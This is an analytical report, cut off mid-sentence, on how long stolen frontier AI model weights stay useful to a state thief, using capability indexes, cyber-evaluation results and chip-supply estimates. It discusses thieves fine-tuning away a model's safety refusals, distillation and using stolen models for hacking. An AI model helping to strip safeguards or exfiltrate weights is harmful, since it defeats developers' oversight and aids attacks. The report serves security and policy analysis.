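# How fast stolen AI model weights lose their value

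## What does a thief gain from stolen weights, and why would the gain fade?

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learns in training. In a leading language model they fill terabytes, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its maker, so the weights of the best American models are an attractive target for a rival state, above all China. But the stolen copy stays the same while other models improve, including the thief's own. How long the copy stays worth having depends on how soon the thief could have got an equally good model another way, and on what the thief does with the copy in the meantime.

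### What the weights contain

During training, developers run enormous amounts of text and other data through the model, and a program gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts the data well. Inference means running the finished model to get answers or work from it. Both use accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's H200 or Huawei's Ascend. Training a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time) uses thousands of these chips for months, while producing a single answer uses a few of them for seconds.

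A thief pays to run the model (inference) but not to train it. RAND (2024), an American research institute, gave this as a main reason for guarding weights in particular, since they combine everything expensive that goes into a model, including computing power, data and training methods. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already had the weights would need only the model's architecture, which is the structure of its network, and computing power for inference, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). A thief might infer the architecture from the weights, and it is hard to keep secret anyway, because many employees need to know it and an engineer can memorize it.

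The thief also escapes supervision. A company that offers its model over the internet can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it can't see what happens with a copy on someone else's chips. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. People routinely do this with models that anyone may download. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on the sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026 with labels that meant someone had removed their safeguards.

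The weights do not, however, include the training data, the chips or the staff, and they reveal little about the methods and know-how behind the model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post, Dave Banerjee concludes that a thief learns little beyond the architecture. Banerjee notes one exception: if the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents, the thief might get trade secrets by asking the model for them. Banerjee also suspects that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the developer's secrets too. A real intrusion could therefore well yield more than the weights alone.

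A state can also obtain capable models without stealing weights. It can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use. China has embraced such models, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who think this is narrowing the American lead. A state can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that US agencies accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models. Distillation doesn't require the stronger model's weights, so it raises the level a thief could have reached without stealing them.

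### The public record of thefts

No public evidence establishes that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. In 2024, RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model, Meta's Llama in 2023, and arguably of a second, a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that Meta had been giving the Llama weights to almost anyone who asked and planned to publish them anyway. As far as Nevo knew, one recipient put them online. Neither leak helps much in judging what a secret copy would be worth to a state, because both gave the whole world the model at once.

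The lack of a proven theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Nevo pointed to the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which investigators attribute to Russian intelligence. It began in 2019, and the intruders had about 14 months of undetected access to American government departments and large companies.

The leading developers' defences are also too weak to rule out a theft. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, explains that level 3 keeps out criminal groups but not skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had already said in its August 2026 risk report that its safeguards do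 not cover the most sophisticated state attacks, and that no frontier developer's do.

### What a state could do with a copy

The least demanding way to use stolen weights is to run a few copies for espionage, cyber operations or weapons research. A government needs only a modest number of accelerators for this, and it will still have the documents it took from a ministry or the weapon it designed after a better model appears. Nevo worried most about this kind of use, and told Rodriguez and Harris that if a model can help someone do something terrible, it is no comfort that its developer has a more capable one a few months later.

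The number of accelerators a thief has limits how much work the model can do across an economy or an army, because every user and every task takes computing time. The benefit also lasts only as long as the stolen model is better than what the thief would otherwise run. Once a domestic model is as good, the theft adds almost nothing.

Wide deployment is also hard to hide. Banerjee notes that a developer could train its model to respond to a secret passphrase in a way no other model would, then try the phrase on a suspicious service. Banerjee also does not expect a state to make money by selling public access. Russia, for instance, lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices.

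A state with an AI industry could instead use the copy to train its own models. It could distil the stolen model as heavily as its chips allowed, with no company to notice the traffic and block it, or it could continue training from the stolen weights. Both take a lot of computing power, first to produce the training material and then to train on it. But the new model would keep what it gained even after the thief retired the stolen copy.

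The most ambitious use of stolen weights is to automate AI research, with many copies of the model writing code, proposing experiments and analysing the results. This requires accelerators to run both the copies and the experiments. It could also produce the largest lasting gain, since a better training method improves every later model.

### Useful life

The gain from a theft is the difference between the stolen model and the best model the thief could otherwise use, whether homemade or downloaded. The useful life of the copy is the time from the theft until that alternative is as good as the stolen model. If the alternative improves at a steady rate,

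useful life = capability gap at the theft ÷ the thief's own yearly progress

or, in symbols, *T* = (*S* − *A*) / *r*, where *S* is the capability of the stolen model, *A* that of the thief's best alternative on the day of the theft, and *r* the number of points by which the alternative improves in a year. The points can come from any common scale of capability. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models.

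Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stolen model scores 160, the thief's best alternative scores 150, and the alternative gains 15 points a year. The alternative catches up in 10/15 of a year, so the stolen model has a useful life of eight months. Suppose also that the victim's models improve by 20 points a year. Three months after the theft, the victim has a model at 165, and the stolen copy is out of date by the victim's standards. But the thief's alternative is only at about 154, so the copy is still the strongest model the thief has. In this example, the copy falls behind the victim's newest model months before it stops being useful to the thief.

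Useful life also differs from capability lag, the figure that researchers usually publish. Capability lag is the number of months since the frontier first reached a trailing model's current level. In the example, the frontier moves 20 points a year and the thief trails by 10, so the lag is six months, while the useful life is eight. In general, for a stolen model that was at the frontier, useful life equals the lag multiplied by the victim's rate of progress and divided by the thief's. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate. A thief that improves more slowly than the victim benefits from the copy for longer than the lag.

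The advantage also shrinks before it ends. If its value is proportional to the remaining gap, the total gain is (*S* − *A*)² / 2*r*. Three quarters of that gain comes in the first half of the useful life, so a state that needs months to get the model running loses the most valuable part. Doubling the initial gap doubles the useful life but quadruples the total gain. In practice, the value will not be exactly proportional to the gap, and some uses may gain nothing from a model below a certain threshold.

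A single score can mislead as well, because the gap may differ between uses. In September 2026, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had hacking abilities in the class of its own Claude Mythos (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). If Anthropic is right, a government that wants help with hacking would gain little by stealing a model of that class, even if GLM-5.3 is well behind at other tasks.

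The formula assumes that the theft doesn't change the thief's own progress. A state that uses the copy to build better models will make the copy obsolete sooner, even though it will have gained more from the theft. The formula also assumes a single theft. A thief who could steal each new model would restore the gap every time. Banerjee thinks a victim would tighten its security after a first theft, but would not be surprised if attackers still had many chances.

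### Years of advantage, or a few months?

Nevo and Banerjee differ over how much the passage of time matters. In 2024, Rodriguez asked Nevo whether stolen weights lose value because the next generation of models soon overtakes them. Nevo thought the point had some force where countries compete to have the most capable models for economic progress, but said a theft might still give the attacker "years of advantage". Nevo called the other things a thief needs, including computing power for inference and some skill in machine learning, "fairly small potatoes" compared with the cost of producing the weights.

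That comparison holds for a thief who wants a few copies. It is less convincing for mass deployment, because a low price per answer doesn't help a country that cannot get enough chips. It also compares the cost of running the model with the cost of training one from nothing, and few states now start from nothing. Banerjee's doubt rests on this last point, because if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, frontier weights add little to what everybody can download. This applies even to a country with no AI industry, the sort of thief for whom "years of advantage" would otherwise be most plausible. For an advantage to last for years, the stolen model would have to be so far ahead at the time of the theft that the best models the thief can get elsewhere would take years to catch up.

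Banerjee's argument, from a post that Banerjee calls hastily written, depends on the size of the lag. It is also weaker for small-scale misuse, which Banerjee lists among the motives for theft. A state planning a particular operation may need the better model for only a few weeks.

Banerjee makes an exception for models that a company uses internally but has not released, provided that they speed up AI research. Banerjee imagines a GPT-8 that makes OpenAI's research five times as fast, and argues that a thief running it in secret could speed up its own research by the same factor, making it far easier for a lagging country to leap ahead. The thief's speedup would probably be smaller, since a laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer of the experiments that the model proposes. Still, the gap at the time of the theft would be wider than any comparison of released models suggests, because outside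 testers cannot measure an unreleased model.

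## How soon do newer models catch up with a stolen one?

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with four other versions in between. That is a new version every 52 days on average, so a thief who took any one of them would usually have held an outdated model within two months. But the models improved much less than the version numbers suggest. These are their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), as Epoch AI calculated them in 2026:

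| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.2 |

GPT-5.1 scored no higher than GPT-5, and GPT-5.4 scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.3 Codex. By March 2026, a stolen copy of GPT-5 would have been four versions out of date but would have scored only six points below the newest version.

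Releases came faster still in the summer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 in about eight weeks, though neither Sonnet 5 nor Opus 5 scored above Fable 5. Chinese companies also release often. Zhipu AI (also called Z.AI) released GLM-5.1 in April, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.4 in late November. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), GLM-5.4 was a redesign built on an existing model, and the company's next flagship was late.

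The trend in the best scores is a better guide than the release dates. Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the scores of models that set a new record when they came out. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering), the record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 among earlier models. If the line held until December 2026, the American frontier would now be at about 169, with a likely range of 165 to 175, and GPT-5.5 would be about ten points behind. However, a Chinese thief would compare the stolen copy with the best Chinese model, which is well below that line.

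### How far behind are Chinese models?

Published estimates of the capability lag range from about one month to 14 months. Much of the spread comes from researchers comparing different models at different times.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. For open-weight models, the strongest of which were Chinese, it found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* attributes the same four-month figure to a report by Mozilla.

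The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, found a longer lag. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the best American models overall, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports. The difference from Epoch AI's estimate comes mostly from the choice of model. On Epoch AI's own scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2, a level the frontier passed with GPT-5 eight and a half months before DeepSeek's release. But a better Chinese model, Kimi K2.6 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had come out four days earlier. It scored nearly two points higher, which puts it about five months behind. A state thief could presumably use both models, so the value of stolen weights depends on how they compare with the better one.

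The lag also varies with the task. Britain's AI Security Institute measured it for hacking, one of the likelier uses of a stolen model, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In the first of two kinds of test, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In the second, models attacked "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack is a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

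AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few networks to test on. A model may also fail to finish a long attack because it loses track of its plan, not because it lacks hacking skill. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

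Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3 followed on 16 July 2026, and AISI and CAISI tested it together within days. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and asked them to build working attacks. The best American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. These results are preliminary and come from only a few tests, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

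### Has China caught up?

Kimi K3 prompted a debate about whether any lag remained. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) said China had gone from being as much as five years behind to just a few months behind. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%.

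These percentages are a poor guide to how long newer models take to catch up. Scores get closer together as models approach the top score on a test, so a 3% difference could take a month or a year to make up.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), makes the most detailed case against the claim. Moonshot's list had no tests of hacking, biology or chemistry, and no serious mathematics apart from a few questions in broader tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

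scaling01 also measured Kimi K3 on two combined indexes. On the one from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models for their users, the lag was only about a month and a half. On the ECI it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Tests of agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the first index, and Chinese companies have improved fastest at those. The ECI estimates from the results themselves how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones, so a good score on an easy test counts for less. scaling01 considers the Artificial Analysis index a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI a measure of general ability.

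That seems right, and it means both sides are partly right. In July 2026, a ministry would have gained little from stealing an American model to use for routine office software, but a lot from stealing one to break into well-built software. scaling01 gives further reasons for thinking the true gap is larger, such as rumours about the size of American models, but these are harder to check. Its provisional ECI estimate for Kimi K3 was also too low, at 155.5; Epoch AI later put the model at 157.3.

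By the end of November, news reports described Chinese companies as falling further behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a projection, not a new measurement, that the gap could reach up to nine months under tighter American restrictions. That figure is close to what CAISI found for DeepSeek in April and within the range Epoch AI has recorded since 2023. Kyle Chan's April estimate in written testimony to Congress, "several months or more", still fits nearly all the evidence.

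### Why a lag is not a forecast

All these lags are measured looking back, but how long stolen weights stay useful depends on the follower's progress from now on. scaling01 makes the same distinction, giving a lag of about five months looking back from Kimi K3, but 11 months looking forward for Chinese models as a group to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a limited set of organisations in April 2026.

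A thief who steals a model right after a jump at the frontier gets more time than Epoch AI's published four-month lag for open models suggests. That lag corresponds to an average gap of 8 points, which a follower gaining 14 points a year needs almost seven months to cover. The lag was shorter because the frontier had just covered the same distance unusually fast, rising from 153.1 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 161.7 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, a rate of about 20 points a year. AISI similarly warned that its own results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

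The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement, because followers improve in steps. Kimi K3 was about five months behind at release. By 1 September no Chinese model in Epoch AI's data had beaten it, so the lag had grown to more than six months without any change in either side's underlying progress.

The lag can also change after it is measured. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capabilities into those that China produces itself and those that come from the United States, for instance through smuggled chips or distillation. Today's lag reflects both, so if the American part shrinks, Chinese progress may slow and a stolen model would stay useful for longer. The Business Times reports signs of such a slowdown. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but it may now come out in the first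 quarter of 2027 or later, partly because American companies have got better at blocking distillation. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

### Two worked examples

If a Chinese agency had copied GPT-5.5 on its release day, 23 April 2026, the best Chinese model would have been Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, then three days old. GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, a gap of 6.6 points. scaling01 estimates that Moonshot's models gain 13.8 points a year, almost the same rate as the frontier. At that rate, Moonshot would have closed the gap in 0.48 years, so the copy would have been useful for just under six months, until mid-October.

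Kimi K3 arrived only twelve weeks after GPT-5.5. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of GPT-5.5. On the ECI it fell just short, scoring 157.3 to GPT-5.5's 158.7 in Epoch AI's September data, which slightly revised the earlier scores. Kimi K3 had closed more than four fifths of the gap to GPT-5.5 in a single release, but no other Chinese model had closed the rest by mid-August. The useful life of a stolen GPT-5.5 would therefore have been under three months for everyday work, judging by the Artificial Analysis index, and at least four months by the stricter ECI.

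The scores are too uncertain to give a more precise estimate. In the spring data, the error range was 155.4 to 165.8 for GPT-5.5 and 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6. These ranges overlap, so the scores alone could not rule out that the two models were equally good on the day of the imagined theft. By September the two ranges had narrowed and no longer overlapped, but about two thirds of the range for GPT-5.5 overlapped with the range for Kimi K3. At 14 points a year, each point corresponds to about 26 days, so an ordinary error of two or three points changes the estimate by about two months.

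A stolen copy of Mythos Preview would have stayed useful for longer. Epoch AI has no score for the model, but scaling01 used Anthropic's own figures to estimate one of 161, with a range of 158 to 166. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the best Chinese model was GLM-5.1, at 150.9. At 14 points a year, closing that ten-point gap would take almost nine months, until about the end of December. In separate projections, scaling01 also has Moonshot and Zhipu catching up in late December, but has Chinese models as a group catching up in March 2027, with a range from December 2026 to June 2027.

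The general scores fit this forecast so far. On 1 September, almost five months after the announcement, the best Chinese model was still nearly four points behind. In hacking, a Chinese model may already have caught up, if Anthropic was right in September to put GLM-5.3 in the same class as Mythos. Only weeks earlier, the joint British and American test had found Kimi K3 far below that level.

If AI development in China slowed, catching up would take much longer. If Moonshot released models half as often, with the same improvement each time, it would gain about 7 points a year and take almost a year to close the 6.6-point gap in the GPT-5.5 example.

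### The cost of a replacement

Another way to value stolen weights is by what it would cost to train an equally good model from scratch. This falls over time as researchers find better methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If *C* is the computing power that the original model took to train, a replacement *t* months later needs

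*C* × 2^(−*t*/8)

Training an equally capable model would still take 59% of the original compute after six months, 35% after a year, and one eighth after two years. Measured this way, stolen weights lose their value slowly. A state with too few chips to train a frontier model would probably still have too few to match that model six months later.

The estimate predates reasoning models, and more recent figures suggest that followers now need far less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, though it labels that number speculative. Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, one eleventh as much, and scored only 1.8 points lower. If the computing power needed halved every eight months, it should have fallen by only about 40% over that period. Better methods alone are unlikely to explain the difference. Companies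 differ in how efficiently they train, and some of the reduction may come from distillation. Still, if a Chinese company can nearly match a six-month-old American model with a tenth of the computing power, that model's weights are worth much less to China than their training cost implies.

The replacement may also be cheaper to run. In AISI's hacking tests, on tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task at list prices and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. A thief doesn't pay list prices, and because they include profit margins, they are only a rough guide to how much computing power each model uses. But if a domestic model could do twice as much work on the same chips, a thief with few chips might switch to it while it was still slightly weaker than the stolen one.

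### Unreleased models

The examples so far assume that the thief takes the model on the day of release, but a thief inside the company's network could take it earlier. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, though scaling01 notes that it may not have been exactly the same version. The best Chinese model in late February was Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2, almost 13 points behind Mythos Preview. With that gap, the same calculation gives a useful life of 11 months instead of nine.

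The difference would be greater if companies kept their best models to themselves for longer. Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to release future frontier models at all. scaling01 had suspected this in July, and thought Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up partly because American companies were holding back. The size of the gap is unknown, but every five points by which an internal model leads the best public one would add more than four months to its useful life. Rivals also can't distil a model they can't query, so they would have one less way to catch up.

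### Dangerous abilities

Nevo argued that a stolen model's harmful abilities remain when a better model appears. If so, how quickly defenders respond matters more for harmful uses than how old the model is.

AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, and describes this lag as a "preparation time". Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and repair weaknesses before equally strong models become available to everyone without safeguards. A theft takes that time away, because the thief has the same model as the defenders from the first day and can remove its safeguards. The thief only has to find one weakness that the defenders have not yet repaired.

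The danger therefore lasts longer for some targets than for others. A software company can release a browser fix within days of learning about a flaw, while hospitals and factories may run old software for years. Protection against a new biological weapon could take longer still, because it may require vaccines or equipment that don't yet exist.

The danger can thus last longer than the stolen copy stays useful. Once China can mount the same attacks with its own models, the stolen one adds nothing to what China can do, but the attacks remain possible.

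## What computing power and skill does it take to use stolen weights, and do chip export controls limit it?

To use stolen weights, a thief must load them into the memory of suitable chips. American companies don't disclose their models' sizes, so the best public stand-in is Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the frontier in July 2026 and whose weights anyone can download.

### One copy

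K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to work with four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. The actual file is about 1.56 terabytes, according to AMD (2026), because some parameters take more than four bits.

vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a guide from the developers of a free program for running models, estimates that K3 needs 1.68 terabytes of memory. A standard server with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators has 1.13 terabytes, so K3 needs two of them, and the guide gives a tested setup with 16 H200s. With newer chips, one server is enough. AMD ran K3 on eight of its MI355X accelerators, and vLLM's guide covers a setup with eight Nvidia B300s. At Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 per B300, those eight chips would cost about $320,000. Moonshot recommends 64 or more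 accelerators for efficiency, but the model can run on fewer.

One copy can also do many jobs at once. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), from the group behind another program for running models, reports up to 2,633 tokens a second per chip on Nvidia hardware. If Huawei's chips ran at a tenth of that speed, 64 of them would produce almost 17,000 tokens a second, enough for more than 300 AI agents working in parallel at 50 tokens a second each.

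A closed American model may be much larger than K3. But 64 Ascend 910C chips, Huawei's best of 2025, have 8.2 terabytes of memory in total, which is more than enough to hold a model four times the size of K3.

### Why memory matters more than raw speed

To write a token, the chips must first read every parameter the token uses from memory. Moonshot AI says K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, which take up 52 gigabytes at four bits each. Huawei's newest chip for this work, the Ascend 950DT, can read 4 terabytes a second, so reading them would take 13 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at about two operations per parameter, would take only 0.2 milliseconds. Dividing the work among 16 chips would shorten both times equally, so the arithmetic units would still be idle most of the time.

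Servers reduce this waste by answering many users at once, so that one reading of the weights can serve several. But they must also store a record of each conversation. By LMSYS's figures, this takes about 27 kilobytes per token for K3, or 27 gigabytes for a conversation at the model's limit of a million tokens.

The links between chips are another bottleneck. Moonshot gives this as its reason for recommending large groups of closely connected accelerators. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) reports that communication between chips took 89% of the average running time in simulations of K3 on 192 setups.

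Arithmetic speed matters more when a model reads a prompt, because the chips can process many tokens together. Huawei's 950PR chip is made for this stage and has cheaper memory that is less than half as fast as the 950DT's. But a chip with fast memory and modest arithmetic speed can be very useful for writing answers. H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, so they are an incomplete measure of how many copies of a stolen model a country could run.

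### Does heavy use make the weights worth less?

A state can cheaply run a few copies of a stolen model, as Nevo argued, but running one for millions of users is expensive. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this expense could make weights less worth stealing.

Ord considers the possibility that training stops growing at about the scale of GPT-4, and that models improve mainly by using more inference on each task, for instance by reasoning for longer. If they came to use 100 times as much, the theft would still save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-sized model, which Ord estimates is falling about fourfold a year. The thief would also have to pay for the extra inference, which would cost far more than the avoided training at anything like the scale on which companies now run leading models. The same chips could also do only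 1% as many tasks, so a thief with few chips would get little from the copy.

The first assumption has not held. Moonshot's models grew from about one trillion parameters to 2.8 trillion in less than a year. Ord also considers the possibility that companies use heavy inference to produce better training material. The benefit would end up in the weights, and a thief would get it without paying for the inference.

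Even where Ord's premise holds, the argument is weak for uses that need few copies. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite a British government finding that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65 with the best public models. An attempt that used 100 times as much inference would cost about £6,500, which any intelligence agency could afford.

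More efficient inference also helps the thief. LMSYS raised K3's speed for a single user from 44 to 113 tokens a second by improving only the software. But that gain is small compared with the increases in computing power per task that Ord has in mind. OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computing power on a task as its smallest reasoning model. Ord's argument still holds for a country that wanted to use a stolen model across its economy, and the number of chips it had would matter a great deal.

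### How many chips does China have?

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese organisations can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It counts chips acquired up to about the end of 2025, along with those that Chinese companies rent abroad:

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
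| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A companion estimate, based on what Chinese AI services would need, came to about the same total. The agreement offers limited reassurance because, according to ChinaTalk, changing the assumed share of chips in use at a given moment by one percentage point changes the result by about 186,000 H100-equivalents.

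The total also understates what China could do with a stolen model. It includes about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules and sold to China until April 2025. The H20 is slow at arithmetic, so all 1.5 million count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But its memory is fast, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference. At 64 chips per copy, the H20s could hold about 23,000 copies of K3.

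Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, adds to this stock each year. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, or at most 6% allowing for error. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Chinese companies bought about 13 million of these stacks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to run out of its share in 2026. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are 950PRs, which don't use HBM.

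Huawei's 2026 output equals about 1.2 million H100s in memory bandwidth, using Epoch AI's chip counts and specifications. Epoch AI also calculated what Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM. Measured by bandwidth, that output equals 0.3 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2028, though the 2028 figure is only about 1 million when measured by arithmetic. The HBM shortage should therefore ease sooner for running models than for training them.

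Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), last updated on 6 November, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s, rising to 104,000 in late December and 141,000 in early 2028. The site uses Ascend 910C chips and the older 910B. If all of them were 910Cs, each worth about 0.77 of an H100, the site would now have about 105,000 chips, enough for 1,600 groups of 64. At the cautious rate used above, those groups could run about half a million agents at once. With only 16 chips per copy, the site could hold about 6,600 copies, but they would run less efficiently.

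These figures assume that every chip works, that Huawei gives the whole site to the stolen model, and that the model is the size of K3. These assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly. Still, a single site could hold far more copies than espionage or weapons research would need. Serving a country of 1.4 billion people would take much more computing power, and the chips are already needed for other work.

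### Export rules and how chips get around them

The United States began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In January 2026, it relaxed the rules for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. Under the new policy, officials would consider each application on its merits if the exporter met certain security requirements, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). They had previously applied a presumption of denial, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) explains. The change does not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B300. The January rule is the latest change in the timeline in ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), published on 3 December.

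Few H200s, if any, have reached China under the new policy. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that Nvidia had sold none there by 24 February. Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China*, a less authoritative source, later reported that about ten Chinese companies had licences for up to 75,000 chips each but had received none. The American licences covered use only inside China, but the Chinese government allowed the companies to use the chips only outside it.

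On 17 November, Nvidia said it would no longer ship licensed chips of the H200's generation to China (Caixin, *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期*, 2026). The announcement does not make clear whether it had shipped any since the spring. Nvidia's sales forecast for the following quarter also excludes China (Wraight, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*, 2026). If Nvidia had filled the ten licences in full, China would have gained up to 750,000 H200s, nearly as much arithmetic capacity as Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026.

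Chips are still being smuggled into China. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. ChinaTalk's median estimate is that smugglers brought in 312,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, within a range of 176,000 to 565,000. The estimate is uncertain enough that ChinaTalk raised its median from 240,000 after prosecutors revealed a single alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Congress is considering further controls, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

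Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, and ChinaTalk describes the controls on this as "weak-to-nonexistent". A spy agency would hardly want to run a stolen American model on servers that an American company might own or inspect. But if Chinese companies move ordinary work to rented chips, they free chips at home for the stolen model.

### Two opposite effects of export controls

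Export controls limit how much work a thief can get out of a stolen model. They also slow the thief's own models, which keeps the stolen one useful for longer. The formulas from the first section show how these effects combine. If the thief devotes *N* chips to the stolen model, the total gain is proportional to

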